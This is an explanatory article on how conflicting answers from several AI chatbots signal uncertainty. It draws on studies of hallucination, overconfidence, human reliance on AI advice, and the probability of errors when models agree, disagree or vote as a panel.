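# Disagreement among AI systems as a warning of uncertainty

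## Why AI systems give different answers, and what a non-expert can learn from it

AI systems disagree when they give answers to the same question that cannot all be true. The most familiar examples are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce plausible continuations of what a user types. Several companies offer these chatbots, so anyone can ask two or three of them the same question. Even a person who knows nothing about the subject can often see that the replies conflict. Researchers have begun to study when that conflict is a useful warning of uncertainty and how people respond to it.

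In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. A dissertation has one title, so at most one of these answers could be right. In fact, all three gave the wrong title and the wrong year, which was 2001.

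Someone who had asked only ChatGPT would have seen a sensible title, a well-known university and a year that was off by one, and nothing in the text would have revealed the mistake. When a second chatbot gives a different answer, the user learns that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one, and both may be wrong.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure tells a user little. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when they had given it themselves with their confidence when a user supplied it. Every model was more confident in its own answers, and its calibration was worse. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. Their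 overconfidence also grew as the questions got harder, so their stated confidence was least reliable where a user would most want help.

### How people judge a single answer

Readers' own judgement does not make up for this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of the models' internal confidence, including many on which a model barely favoured one option, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

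When the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, here the chance that a person rates a random right answer above a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations did not convey it.

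In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of roughly 60 to 120 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a nine-word statement of the answer. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement. People were sensibly less confident when an explanation included a phrase such as "I am not sure", and their estimates improved when the researchers selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence.

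The participants' answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, where they also chose an answer themselves, they went with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A person without the relevant knowledge can learn that an answer is doubtful and still not know a better one. The same is probably true of a warning based on disagreement, which gives non-experts a reason to look further or hold off but does not supply the answer.

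The models in this study are old. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports a much lower rate of invented answers for GPT-5, though not zero. But the relevant finding here is about readers, and there is no obvious reason why they would notice errors more easily when the errors are rarer and the prose is equally fluent.

### Why the answers differ

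A language model normally produces an answer by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text, rather than by looking the answer up. The software then usually picks a fragment at random, choosing more probable ones more often, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT sometimes naming Japan and sometimes Hong Kong as the country with the highest life expectancy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

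How much this variation tells the user depends on how the model's probabilities are spread across possible answers. If one answer has almost all the probability, the model gives it nearly every time. Three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts suggest that the model had no basis for any of them. A model that usually answers correctly can also give a wrong answer by chance, which is why *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists random sampling among the sources of false answers. Two incompatible replies mean that at least one is wrong if the question has only one right answer, but not if the request is open-ended, such as for a cat's name.

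The scattered birthdays are errors, and Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out, so it can learn them only from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the paper shows, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

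Two models guessing a birthday they don't know will seldom give the same wrong date, because there are 364 to choose from, so disagreement can expose guesses of this kind. But not every error comes from missing knowledge. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" requires no information beyond the question, and the answer is 1. DeepSeek's model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other companies' chatbots gave answers as high as 6 and 7.

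Models also disagree because their training data differs. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes a question about a film role for which one model's training data covered several versions of the film, while another's covered only the 2016 version. The second model could answer only Scarlett Johansson, which was one of several correct answers. Larger models in the study recognised more of the valid answers. Two chatbots may therefore give different answers because of a gap in what one of them has learned, even though both answers are correct.

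Many chatbots now search the web or a collection of documents before they answer, a step known as retrieval. Two chatbots may read different pages, or pages from different years, and one may not search at all. The effect can be large even when the underlying model stays the same. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites a test called FreshQA, on which search results improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. If the user wants current information, an answer from an old page is an error, and disagreement between the chatbots is a valid warning of it. If each reply gives the date of its figures, the two may not conflict.

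AI systems can also give different answers because a question has more than one meaning. *Annie* has screen versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014, each with a different actress in the title role, so "Who played Annie?" has three right answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which uses this example, found that models can often recognise such a question as ambiguous when asked to analyse it, but that in ordinary use they usually pick one version and answer without asking the user which is meant. The life-expectancy question is also somewhat ambiguous, since Hong Kong is not a sovereign state and some lists of countries leave it out.

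Researchers can separate this cause from the others. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions put to clinical databases, first fixed the possible readings of each question and then drew three answers from the model for each reading. If answers still differ once the reading is fixed, the difference comes from the model and points to error; otherwise, it came from the question. A user can run a rough version of this test by adding "in the 1982 film" to the question and asking again.

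On questions of value, two chatbots can disagree without either being mistaken. For example, whether to ban cars from a city centre depends on how one weighs convenience against clean air. If one chatbot recommends a ban and another opposes it, their replies may contain false factual claims, about traffic or shop takings for instance, but the opposed recommendations do not show that they do. At most, the disagreement shows that a single chatbot's recommendation was not the only reasonable one, which is still useful to know.

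### Which differences count

Two replies almost never match word for word, so a user who treated every difference as a warning would see warnings constantly. Lee and colleagues sorted the differences within 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies into five types, and the most common was mere rewording. Software that compares answers also has to discount differences in wording. For example, *What Is a Clarification?* treats two differently written database queries as the same answer if they return the same information.

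Differences in detail are harder to interpret. Suppose two chatbots both name Hong Kong, but one credits the diet and the other credits the hospitals. Both explanations could be true, so the difference shows only that each reply was selective. Details can also contradict each other, as when one reply puts life expectancy at 83 and the other at 86 for the same year. These replies disagree about the figure but still agree on the main answer. A difference proves that at least one system is wrong only if the two statements can't both be true on the same reading of the question and for the same date. Even then, the user can only estimate how likely it is that the answer they meant to rely on contains the error.

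### Measuring whether people follow advice

A warning is useful if it changes what people do in the right cases. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, as when a reader copies ChatGPT's 2002 date into an encyclopaedia. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right, as when a reader who has seen a chatbot miscount the Ds throws out its correct conversion of miles into kilometres. A warning that makes people distrust everything reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) distinguishes between raising trust in an AI and helping people tell, case by case, when it deserves trust. It cites an earlier experiment in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Anything that made people follow that AI more often would have raised their scores,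 whether or not they had learned to spot its mistakes.

Most experiments use one procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question, sees the advice and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a multi-step design of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, for example, showed participants a profile of an American from around 1994, with age, education, occupation and the like, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, read an AI's prediction with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer and a new rating. When the question has two options and the person and the AI differ at first, four things can happen:

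| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly keeps the first answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly follows the AI |

Studies disagree on how to treat cases where a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice. If a person is wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed would count this as over-reliance, while another ten use a method that excludes such cases. Excluding them seems sounder for judging the effect of advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from an answer the person had already given.

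The switch fraction is based on the same reasoning. It is the share of answers initially different from the AI's that people then changed to match. Someone who differs from the AI on ten questions and switches to its answer on four has a switch fraction of 0.4. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used this measure in an experiment on predicting the outcomes of speed dates. Simple agreement gives a higher figure. With a single AI adviser in the income task, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants ended up agreeing with the AI 86% of the time, but their switch fraction was 0.54.

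A switch fraction measures how willing people are to follow the AI, not how well they judge when to follow it. Those participants switched in 59% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in about 51% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Yin and colleagues found that a label could change how often people switched. Among 1,994 people who all saw identical predictions, those who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched more often than those who read 60% or 70%. Such a label is the same for every question, so it cannot help people tell which answers to follow. Disagreement between models could in principle help, because it varies from one question to the next.

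The procedure does not fully fit someone using two chatbots, because it requires the person to answer first, and someone asking for the title of a stranger's dissertation has no answer to give. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) fits better. It models a decision-maker who receives one recommendation from a human and one from an AI, and defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ. If a second chatbot replaces the human, the model describes a user who has two incompatible answers and no opinion of their own.

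## What agreement and disagreement each imply

A user with two incompatible answers knows that at least one is wrong, even if they have no opinion of their own. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes made this point about people whose judgements diverge. Goldman (2001) starts from a similar point in *Experts*, a philosophical study of how a novice should choose between rival experts. The novice may have some reason to believe each expert taken alone, but cannot reasonably believe both at once. If the experts agree, they may both be right or may both have made the same mistake.

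### What disagreement proves

Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 yes/no questions and disagree on 30 of them. Each disagreement contains at least one wrong answer, so the 200 answers include at least 30 errors, and the pair's average error rate is at least 15%. In general, the average error rate of two models is at least half the rate at which they disagree. One chatbot may have made all 30 errors, but a user who needs 90% accuracy from both knows that at least one falls short.

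Agreement gives no such bound. If the chatbots agree on all 100 questions, their error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

A user can measure how often AI systems disagree with just a list of questions and no answer key. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) relies on the same fact in a more technical setting, where researchers can estimate how often a group of models disagrees from data without correct answers attached.

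For yes/no questions, the bound follows from an exact relation in which the two models' average error rate equals half their disagreement rate plus the rate at which both are wrong together. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) credits this decomposition to Lacasse and colleagues. A user can count the disagreements but needs an answer key to count the joint errors. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time might disagree on 32% of questions and be wrong together on 4%, or disagree on 16% and be wrong together on 12%. In the second case, a user would see half as many disagreements and might well conclude that the models were better, although their error rates are the same.

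*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build a family of alarms for language models that grade other models' work when nobody has the correct grades. The user sets a standard, such as "more than two thirds right in every category". The software checks, for every possible make-up of the missing answer key, whether both graders could meet the standard. If no answer key would allow it, the alarm goes off.

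The worked example has two graders comparing 25 pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, a grader had to choose the first reply, the second reply or a tie. As Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, reports the totals, GPT-4 chose the first reply 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. The other grader, a combined vote of the people who built the test, had totals of 5, 10 and 10. Now apply the two-thirds standard:

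- GPT-4 declared only 3 ties, so it can be more than two thirds right on ties only if the key contains at most 4 of them.
- GPT-4 chose the first reply only 4 times, so the key can contain at most 5 such verdicts.
- The human graders chose the second reply only 10 times, so the key can contain at most 14 of those.

These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must fall short whatever the right answers are. Corrada-Emmanuel's paper reports a much lower threshold, at which any standard above 46% would set off the alarm. That figure appears to be a mistake. If the answer key contained 6, 15 and 4 of the three verdicts, both graders could have got at least two thirds right in every category, so a standard of 50% or 60% would not set off the alarm.

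If the questions have right answers, the method never raises an alarm when both graders meet the standard. Some of this test's questions may not have right answers, since human experts agreed with one another on only about 80% of its comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel likens the alarms to smoke alarms, which cannot determine the cause of a problem or how to fix it. The method's alarms also do not identify which grader is at fault, and they can never detect when graders agree but are wrong.

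### Two models and a yes/no question

Agreement among AI systems does not prove that an answer is right, but most users do not need proof. They want to know how far to trust the answer, and agreement is evidence about that. The strength of this evidence is easiest to see in odds. If a model is right 80% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 4:1, or four right answers for every wrong one.

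Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time, and that the two models make their errors independently, so one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. On yes/no questions, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They disagree the remaining 32% of the time, and each is right in half of those cases. The odds that the first model is right are therefore 16:1 (64 to 4) when the two agree and 1:1 (16 to 16) when they disagree.

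Agreement multiplies the original odds by four and disagreement divides them by four, so the two are equally informative. Disagreement has a larger effect in percentages, lowering the user's confidence from 80% to 50%, while agreement raises it only to 94%. But agreement happens about twice as often, so the average change in confidence is zero.

Agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose both are still right 80% of the time, but they are wrong together on 12% of questions instead of 4%. Then each is wrong alone on 8%, they disagree on 16%, and both are right on 72%. When they agree, the odds that their answer is right are 72 to 12, or 6:1. When they disagree, the odds that a given model is right are 8 to 8, still 1:1. The table covers the whole range for two 80% models.

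| Both wrong | Both right | Models disagree | Odds the first model is right if they agree | Odds if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% | Certain | 1:1 |
| 4% (independent errors) | 64% | 32% | 16:1 | 1:1 |
| 12% | 72% | 16% | 6:1 | 1:1 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 4:1 | Never happens |

In the last row, the second model makes every mistake the first one makes. It never disagrees, and its agreement leaves the odds unchanged at 4:1. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers who agree with the guru add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each is as reliable as the guru.

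Goldman also uses Bayes's theorem to give the general rule. Agreement from a second adviser multiplies the odds that the first is right by the chance of agreement if the first is right, divided by the chance of agreement if the first is wrong. With independent errors, the second model agrees with a right answer 80% of the time and with a wrong one 20% of the time, which gives a factor of 4. With the larger overlap, the figures are 90% and 60%, and the factor drops to 1.5. For a blind follower, both figures are 100% and the factor is 1. Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for an adviser who is just as likely to go along with a false claim as with a true one.

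The same rule shows why disagreement remains just as informative when models share more errors. With independent errors, the second model contradicts a right answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. With the larger overlap, those rates halve to 10% and 40%, so a contradiction is still four times as likely when the first model is wrong. The asymmetry between agreement and disagreement in this example therefore comes entirely from shared errors, cases in which two or more models give the same wrong answer. Shared errors are common in practice. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that three leading models from different companies made the same error at 7.7 times the rate that independence would predict.

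Shared errors make disagreement rarer but no less reliable as a warning. The second model agrees with 20% of the first model's wrong answers if errors are independent, and with 60% given the larger overlap. These are missed warnings, because the answer is wrong but the user sees no conflict. False alarms, in which the models disagree although the first model is right, also become rarer, falling from 20% of its right answers to 10%.

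*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit that used disagreements between two model configurations to build a queue of cases for human review. The audit did not treat a case as settled when the configurations agreed, because both might have made the same error, lacked the same source or relied on the same outdated knowledge.

Models can make the same errors without copying each other. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each model is right 60% of the time, independently. Each is right 80% of the time overall. But they are wrong together on 8% of questions, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set, and the odds that an agreed answer is right fall from 16:1 to 8.5:1. Any real set of questions mixes easy and hard ones, so some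 overlap of this kind is almost unavoidable. On the hard questions alone, the odds are 36:16, or a little over 2:1, so a user who knew that a question was hard would trust agreement on it even less.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add support to the first. The second adviser may reach the same conclusion by a separate route, as when two witnesses see the same event, or may check the first adviser's reasons for flaws. Someone who pastes one chatbot's answer into another and asks whether it is correct is hoping for the second kind of support. If the second chatbot tends to agree with whatever it reads, its approval is little evidence that the answer is correct.

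Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's account of followers is not true in general and that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might supply some evidence of a guru's reliability by comparing several gurus' records before choosing one. Similarly, a developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one may have picked the large one for its high scores. That is a reason to trust the large model generally, but hardly a reason to trust it more on the question at hand, because the imitator would probably repeat any mistake the large model made.

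### Questions with many possible answers

If two models both get a yes/no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. When a question has more possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways, so their agreement is much stronger evidence that they are right.

If two independent 80% models instead answer questions with ten options, and each spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong ones, both are still right 64% of the time. Both are wrong 4% of the time, but they choose the same wrong option in only one ninth of those cases, or 0.44% of all questions. The odds that an agreed answer is right are therefore 64 to 0.44, or 144:1. Disagreement becomes a slightly worse sign, because both models may now be wrong when they disagree. The odds that the first is right are then 9:11, or 45%. Agreement multiplies the original odds of 4:1 by 36, while disagreement divides them by about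 5, so agreement is much the stronger signal here.

Even quite poor models can be reliable when they agree. Suppose two chatbots can correctly recall only one birthday in five and otherwise pick a date at random. If they independently give the same date for someone, the odds that it is right are nearly 23:1, even though either chatbot alone would be wrong four times out of five.

All this depends on the errors being scattered. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove a general version, in which high agreement can be wrong only if the errors concentrate on one answer. If the most popular wrong answer never accounts for more than half of the wrong responses, any answer given in more than half of all responses must be right. If it never accounts for more than a third of them, a share above one third is enough. If all the errors go to one wrong answer, no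 level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on models that read images. They drew the same data as a chart in eight styles and asked the same question about each version. When a model's most common answer was wrong, its errors were fairly concentrated. In the typical case, an answer would have needed between two thirds and three quarters of the responses before agreement guaranteed that it was correct. These figures come from repeated answers by one model at a time, so they do not apply directly to comparisons between different chatbots.

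*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) put the same questions to a panel of different models. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the models never all gave the same wrong answer. A wrong calculation can end in almost any number, so wrong answers tend to differ. But on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the whole panel chose the same wrong option 14.3% of the time.

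The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the difference, though Liu attributes it to the way the format forces wrong answers to coincide. Three models that were always wrong, and spread their choices evenly over nine wrong options, would all choose the same one on about 1.2% of questions, and adding a fourth model would lower that rate. A rate of 14.3% means that several models favored the same wrong options. Liu's formula allows for this by multiplying the chance that all the models are wrong by the chance that they all choose the same tempting answer.

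Test designers write wrong options to be tempting, and everyday questions often have tempting wrong answers too, such as a popular myth or last year's figure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If the two 80% models did the same and were both wrong on 12% of questions, the odds that an answer they agreed on was right would be about 7:1. Agreement on a question with ten options would then be barely more informative than agreement on a yes/no question. The 144:1 figure therefore fits birthdays and long calculations better than questions on which many people hold the same wrong belief.

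### When one model is much better than the other

Disagreement brought the odds to exactly 1:1 in the yes/no examples because the two models were equally accurate. When one model is more accurate, the user should usually side with it.

Suppose two models answer yes/no questions, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. If their errors are independent, only the better model is right on 38% of questions (0.95 × 0.4), and only the weaker one is right on 3% (0.05 × 0.6). They therefore disagree on 41% of questions, and the better model is right in about 93% of those cases (38/41). A disagreement lowers the user's confidence in the better model only from 95% to 93%. Someone who relies on that model and treats every disagreement as a warning will see warnings on 41% of questions, and about 93% of them will be false alarms.

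The same disagreement cuts the weaker model's chance of being right from 60% to 7%, which matters to anyone who relied on it. A user who doesn't know which model is better and picks one of the two conflicting answers at random will be right half the time.

Shared errors have a stranger effect here than they do between equals, because they can make agreement a reason to trust the answer less. Suppose the 95% model fails only on the hardest questions and the 60% model fails on all of those as well. Whenever they disagree, the better model is certain to be right. They are both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 5%, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 12:1, compared with 19:1 for the better model alone.

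Disagreement stops being a warning well before that extreme. If their errors were independent, these two models would both be wrong on 2% of questions. If that figure rises to just over 3%, the weaker model is as likely to contradict the better one when the better one is right as when it is wrong. It is then one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, and neither its agreement nor its disagreement is evidence about whether the better model is right. Above that figure, a contradiction from the weaker model is mildly reassuring. Someone who pays for a leading chatbot and checks it against a much weaker free one may be close to this situation without knowing it, because it depends on how often the two models are wrong on the same questions.

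### Counting votes in a panel

With three or more advisers, logic alone still sets a minimum number of wrong answers. If five models answer a yes/no question and split 3 to 2, at least two are wrong. If they split 4 to 1, at least one is. Concluding more requires assumptions, and the standard ones come from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. His 1785 theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, concerns a group that settles a yes/no question by majority vote. If every member is right more often than not, and the members err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

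A user with a set of answers on the screen wants something slightly different, namely the chance that this particular majority is right, given how the votes fell. If every adviser is right 80% of the time and the user starts with no leaning either way, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 4 and each vote against divides them by 4. Opposing votes cancel, and only the margin is left. A 3 to 2 split has a margin of one, so its majority has odds of 4:1, the same as one adviser's word. A 4 to 1 split has a margin of three and gives 4 × 4 × 4, or 64:1. For a panel of five, the possibilities look like this:

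| Split | How often it occurs | Odds the majority is right | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 33% | 1,024:1 | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 42% | 64:1 | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 26% | 4:1 | 80% |

A person who asks five chatbots and gets a 3 to 2 split has therefore learned no more than if they had asked one. A 4 to 1 split also contains a disagreement, but it is much stronger evidence than a single opinion, and stronger even than two models agreeing, which gives odds of 16:1.

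List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows a surprising consequence of the rule. If a jury of 12 votes unanimously and a group of 1,000 splits 507 to 493, the margins are 12 and 14, so by Condorcet's formula the second verdict is more likely to be correct. Few people would trust the second verdict more, and there are good reasons to hesitate.

The rule that only the margin matters assumes the user knows how accurate the advisers are. A group that splits 507 to 493 looks very much like a group that is guessing. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson treat the advisers' accuracy as unknown and use the vote as evidence about it, and the size of the panel then matters as well as the margin. Suppose a user thinks that any accuracy between 50% and 100% is equally likely. A unanimous vote of 12 then gives odds of about 8,000:1 that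 the majority is right, while the 507 to 493 split gives only about 2:1. A 3 to 0 vote gives 15:1 and a 4 to 1 vote gives 8:1, although the margin is the same. One adviser's answer gives 3:1 but a 3 to 2 split gives only 1.9:1, so the split leaves this user less certain than a single answer would. Someone consulting chatbots in an unfamiliar field is probably closer to this user's position than to that of someone who knows how accurate the advisers are.

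The odds also depend, as List points out, on how likely the answer was before anyone voted. If one patient in 100 has a disease, and five systems that are each right 80% of the time vote 4 to 1 that this patient has it, the vote multiplies the starting odds of 1:99 by 64. The patient then has only about a 39% chance of being ill.

The systems must also be equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose each system detects 90% of real cases but correctly clears only 60% of healthy patients. A "yes" vote then multiplies the odds of disease by only 2.25, because 40% of healthy patients also get a "yes", while a "no" vote divides the odds by 6. With a 3 to 2 vote for "yes", the combined evidence favors "no" by about 3 to 1.

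The most serious problem is again shared error. If three of the five models are in effect copies of one another, a 3 to 2 split in their favour amounts to one vote against two. The odds are then 4:1 against the majority instead of 4:1 for it. Goldman likewise concludes that a smaller group of human experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other. Since a novice often knows little about the experts' reliability or independence, in many situations the count alone does not settle which side to believe.

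### Why large panels almost always show dissent

Adding advisers to a panel makes its majority more reliable, but it also makes the user more likely to see dissent, because more advisers have the chance to be wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compare these two effects under Condorcet's favourable assumptions: a yes/no question and independent advisers who are all equally accurate.

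If five advisers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, even though at least one of them dissents 67% of the time. With eleven advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, even though at least one dissents 98% of the time.

Sasahara and colleagues use a stricter definition of what they call visible dissent, requiring at least two votes on each side. By that definition, the five advisers divide 26% of the time and the eleven 89%. Under either definition, dissent becomes almost certain as the panel grows, unless the advisers are always right. Even with 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent on about 61% of questions, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

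Both probabilities approach 100%, so Sasahara and colleagues ask which approaches it faster. The answer depends on whether the advisers' accuracy, p, is above or below 4/5. This threshold comes from the ways each event can fail to happen.

When all n advisers on a large panel give the same answer, they are nearly always all right. The probability that all n are right is pⁿ.

The majority fails when at least half of the advisers are wrong. In a large panel, most failures are near ties. Each arrangement with half the advisers right and half wrong has probability (p(1 − p))^(n/2). There are roughly 2ⁿ = 4^(n/2) such arrangements (the exact number is somewhat smaller, but not by enough to affect the comparison for large n). Multiplying the two gives a chance of failure of about (4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

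Dissent is more likely than a correct majority if unanimity is less likely than a failed majority:

pⁿ < (4p(1 − p))^(n/2)

Taking the nth root of both sides and squaring gives p² < 4p(1 − p). Dividing by p leaves p < 4(1 − p), which is true when p is below 4/5. At 70% accuracy, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of unanimity by 0.7 and the chance of a failed majority by about 0.92, so the chance of unanimity shrinks much faster. At 90%, the factors are 0.9 and 0.6, so the chance of a failed majority shrinks faster. At exactly 80%, both factors are 0.8, and Sasahara and colleagues prove that a correct majority stays ahead at every panel size, by a margin that soon becomes negligible.

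When advisers are less than 80% accurate, the group size at which dissent overtakes depends on how dissent is defined. With advisers who are 70% accurate, it takes six if a single dissenter counts and 14 if there must be at least two advisers on each side. Under the stricter definition, it takes six advisers at 60% accuracy and 32 at 75%.

Passing the crossing point does not make the majority more likely to be wrong. Division and a correct majority often occur together, as they do on 89% of questions with 14 advisers at 70%. The 4/5 line has no special importance for someone deciding whether to believe an answer. In a large panel, the presence of dissent tells that person almost nothing, because someone dissents nearly every time. Even among five advisers at 80%, learning only that somebody dissented lowers the chance that the majority is right from 94% to 91%. Learning that the split was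 3 to 2 lowers it to 80%, and learning that it was 4 to 1 raises it to 98.5%. An interface that reports only "the models disagree" therefore leaves out most of the information in the votes.

A user who becomes more cautious after a narrow split is not necessarily overreacting. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

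Average accuracy can also mislead. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions on which advisers are right 70% of the time on average. In one set, all questions are equally difficult. In the other, half are easy (89% accuracy) and half are hard (51%, close to chance). A panel of 14 gets a correct majority on 94% of the first set but only 76% of the second, because voting barely improves accuracy on the hard questions. Visible dissent is also less common on the second set (73% instead of 95%), so a user who preferred the panel that disagreed less often would choose the less accurate one.

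Shared errors can also produce misleading agreement. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate, and varied how strongly their errors were correlated. The panel divided on 95% of questions when errors were independent, about 82% when they were moderately correlated, and 63% when they were strongly correlated. All 14 advisers gave the same wrong answer on one question in 20 million, one in about 2,000, and one in about 66, respectively. Correlation does not always reduce disagreement, however. Sasahara and colleagues also construct a panel of four with positively correlated errors that divides on 40% of questions, compared with 26% for an independent panel. A panel that rarely disagrees may therefore have members who make the same mistakes, or it may be answering easy questions, and the user cannot tell which from the votes alone.

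## How often models disagree, and how often they are wrong together

Suppose someone asks both chatbots from the earlier example, each 80% accurate, the same 1,000 yes/no questions and checks the first chatbot's answers against the second's. The first chatbot gets 200 answers wrong, and the comparison catches an error whenever the second chatbot disagrees. The more their errors overlap, the fewer the comparison catches.

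| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Wrong together on 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 320 | 160 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 160 | 80 |
| Missed warnings | 40 | 120 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

In both columns, half of the disagreements are false alarms, so a user who investigated every disagreement would see no sign that three times as many errors were going unnoticed.

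Many chatbots now answer more than 80% of questions correctly, at least on some subjects. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found an average accuracy of 88.1% on questions about emerging news. Gemini 3 Flash got roughly one question in 22 wrong and GPT-5 one in 7, or about 45 and 143 per 1,000. If the questions were yes/no and the two models' errors were independent, a user who checked every Gemini answer against GPT-5 would catch about 39 of Gemini's 45 errors, but would also get about 136 false alarms. Shared errors would reduce both numbers.

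### How much real models' errors overlap

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. All 37 missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. For each pair of models, Bradley counted how often they picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Every pair did so more often than if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. The median excess was 13 standard deviations, partly because a typical pair had more than 4,500 such questions, enough to make even a modest excess very unlikely to be chance.

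Some of these errors were due to flawed questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of those cases the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right. But Bradley found that such cases were exceptions. On most of the 160 questions, the key was sound and the models split between several wrong options, though less evenly than chance would predict.

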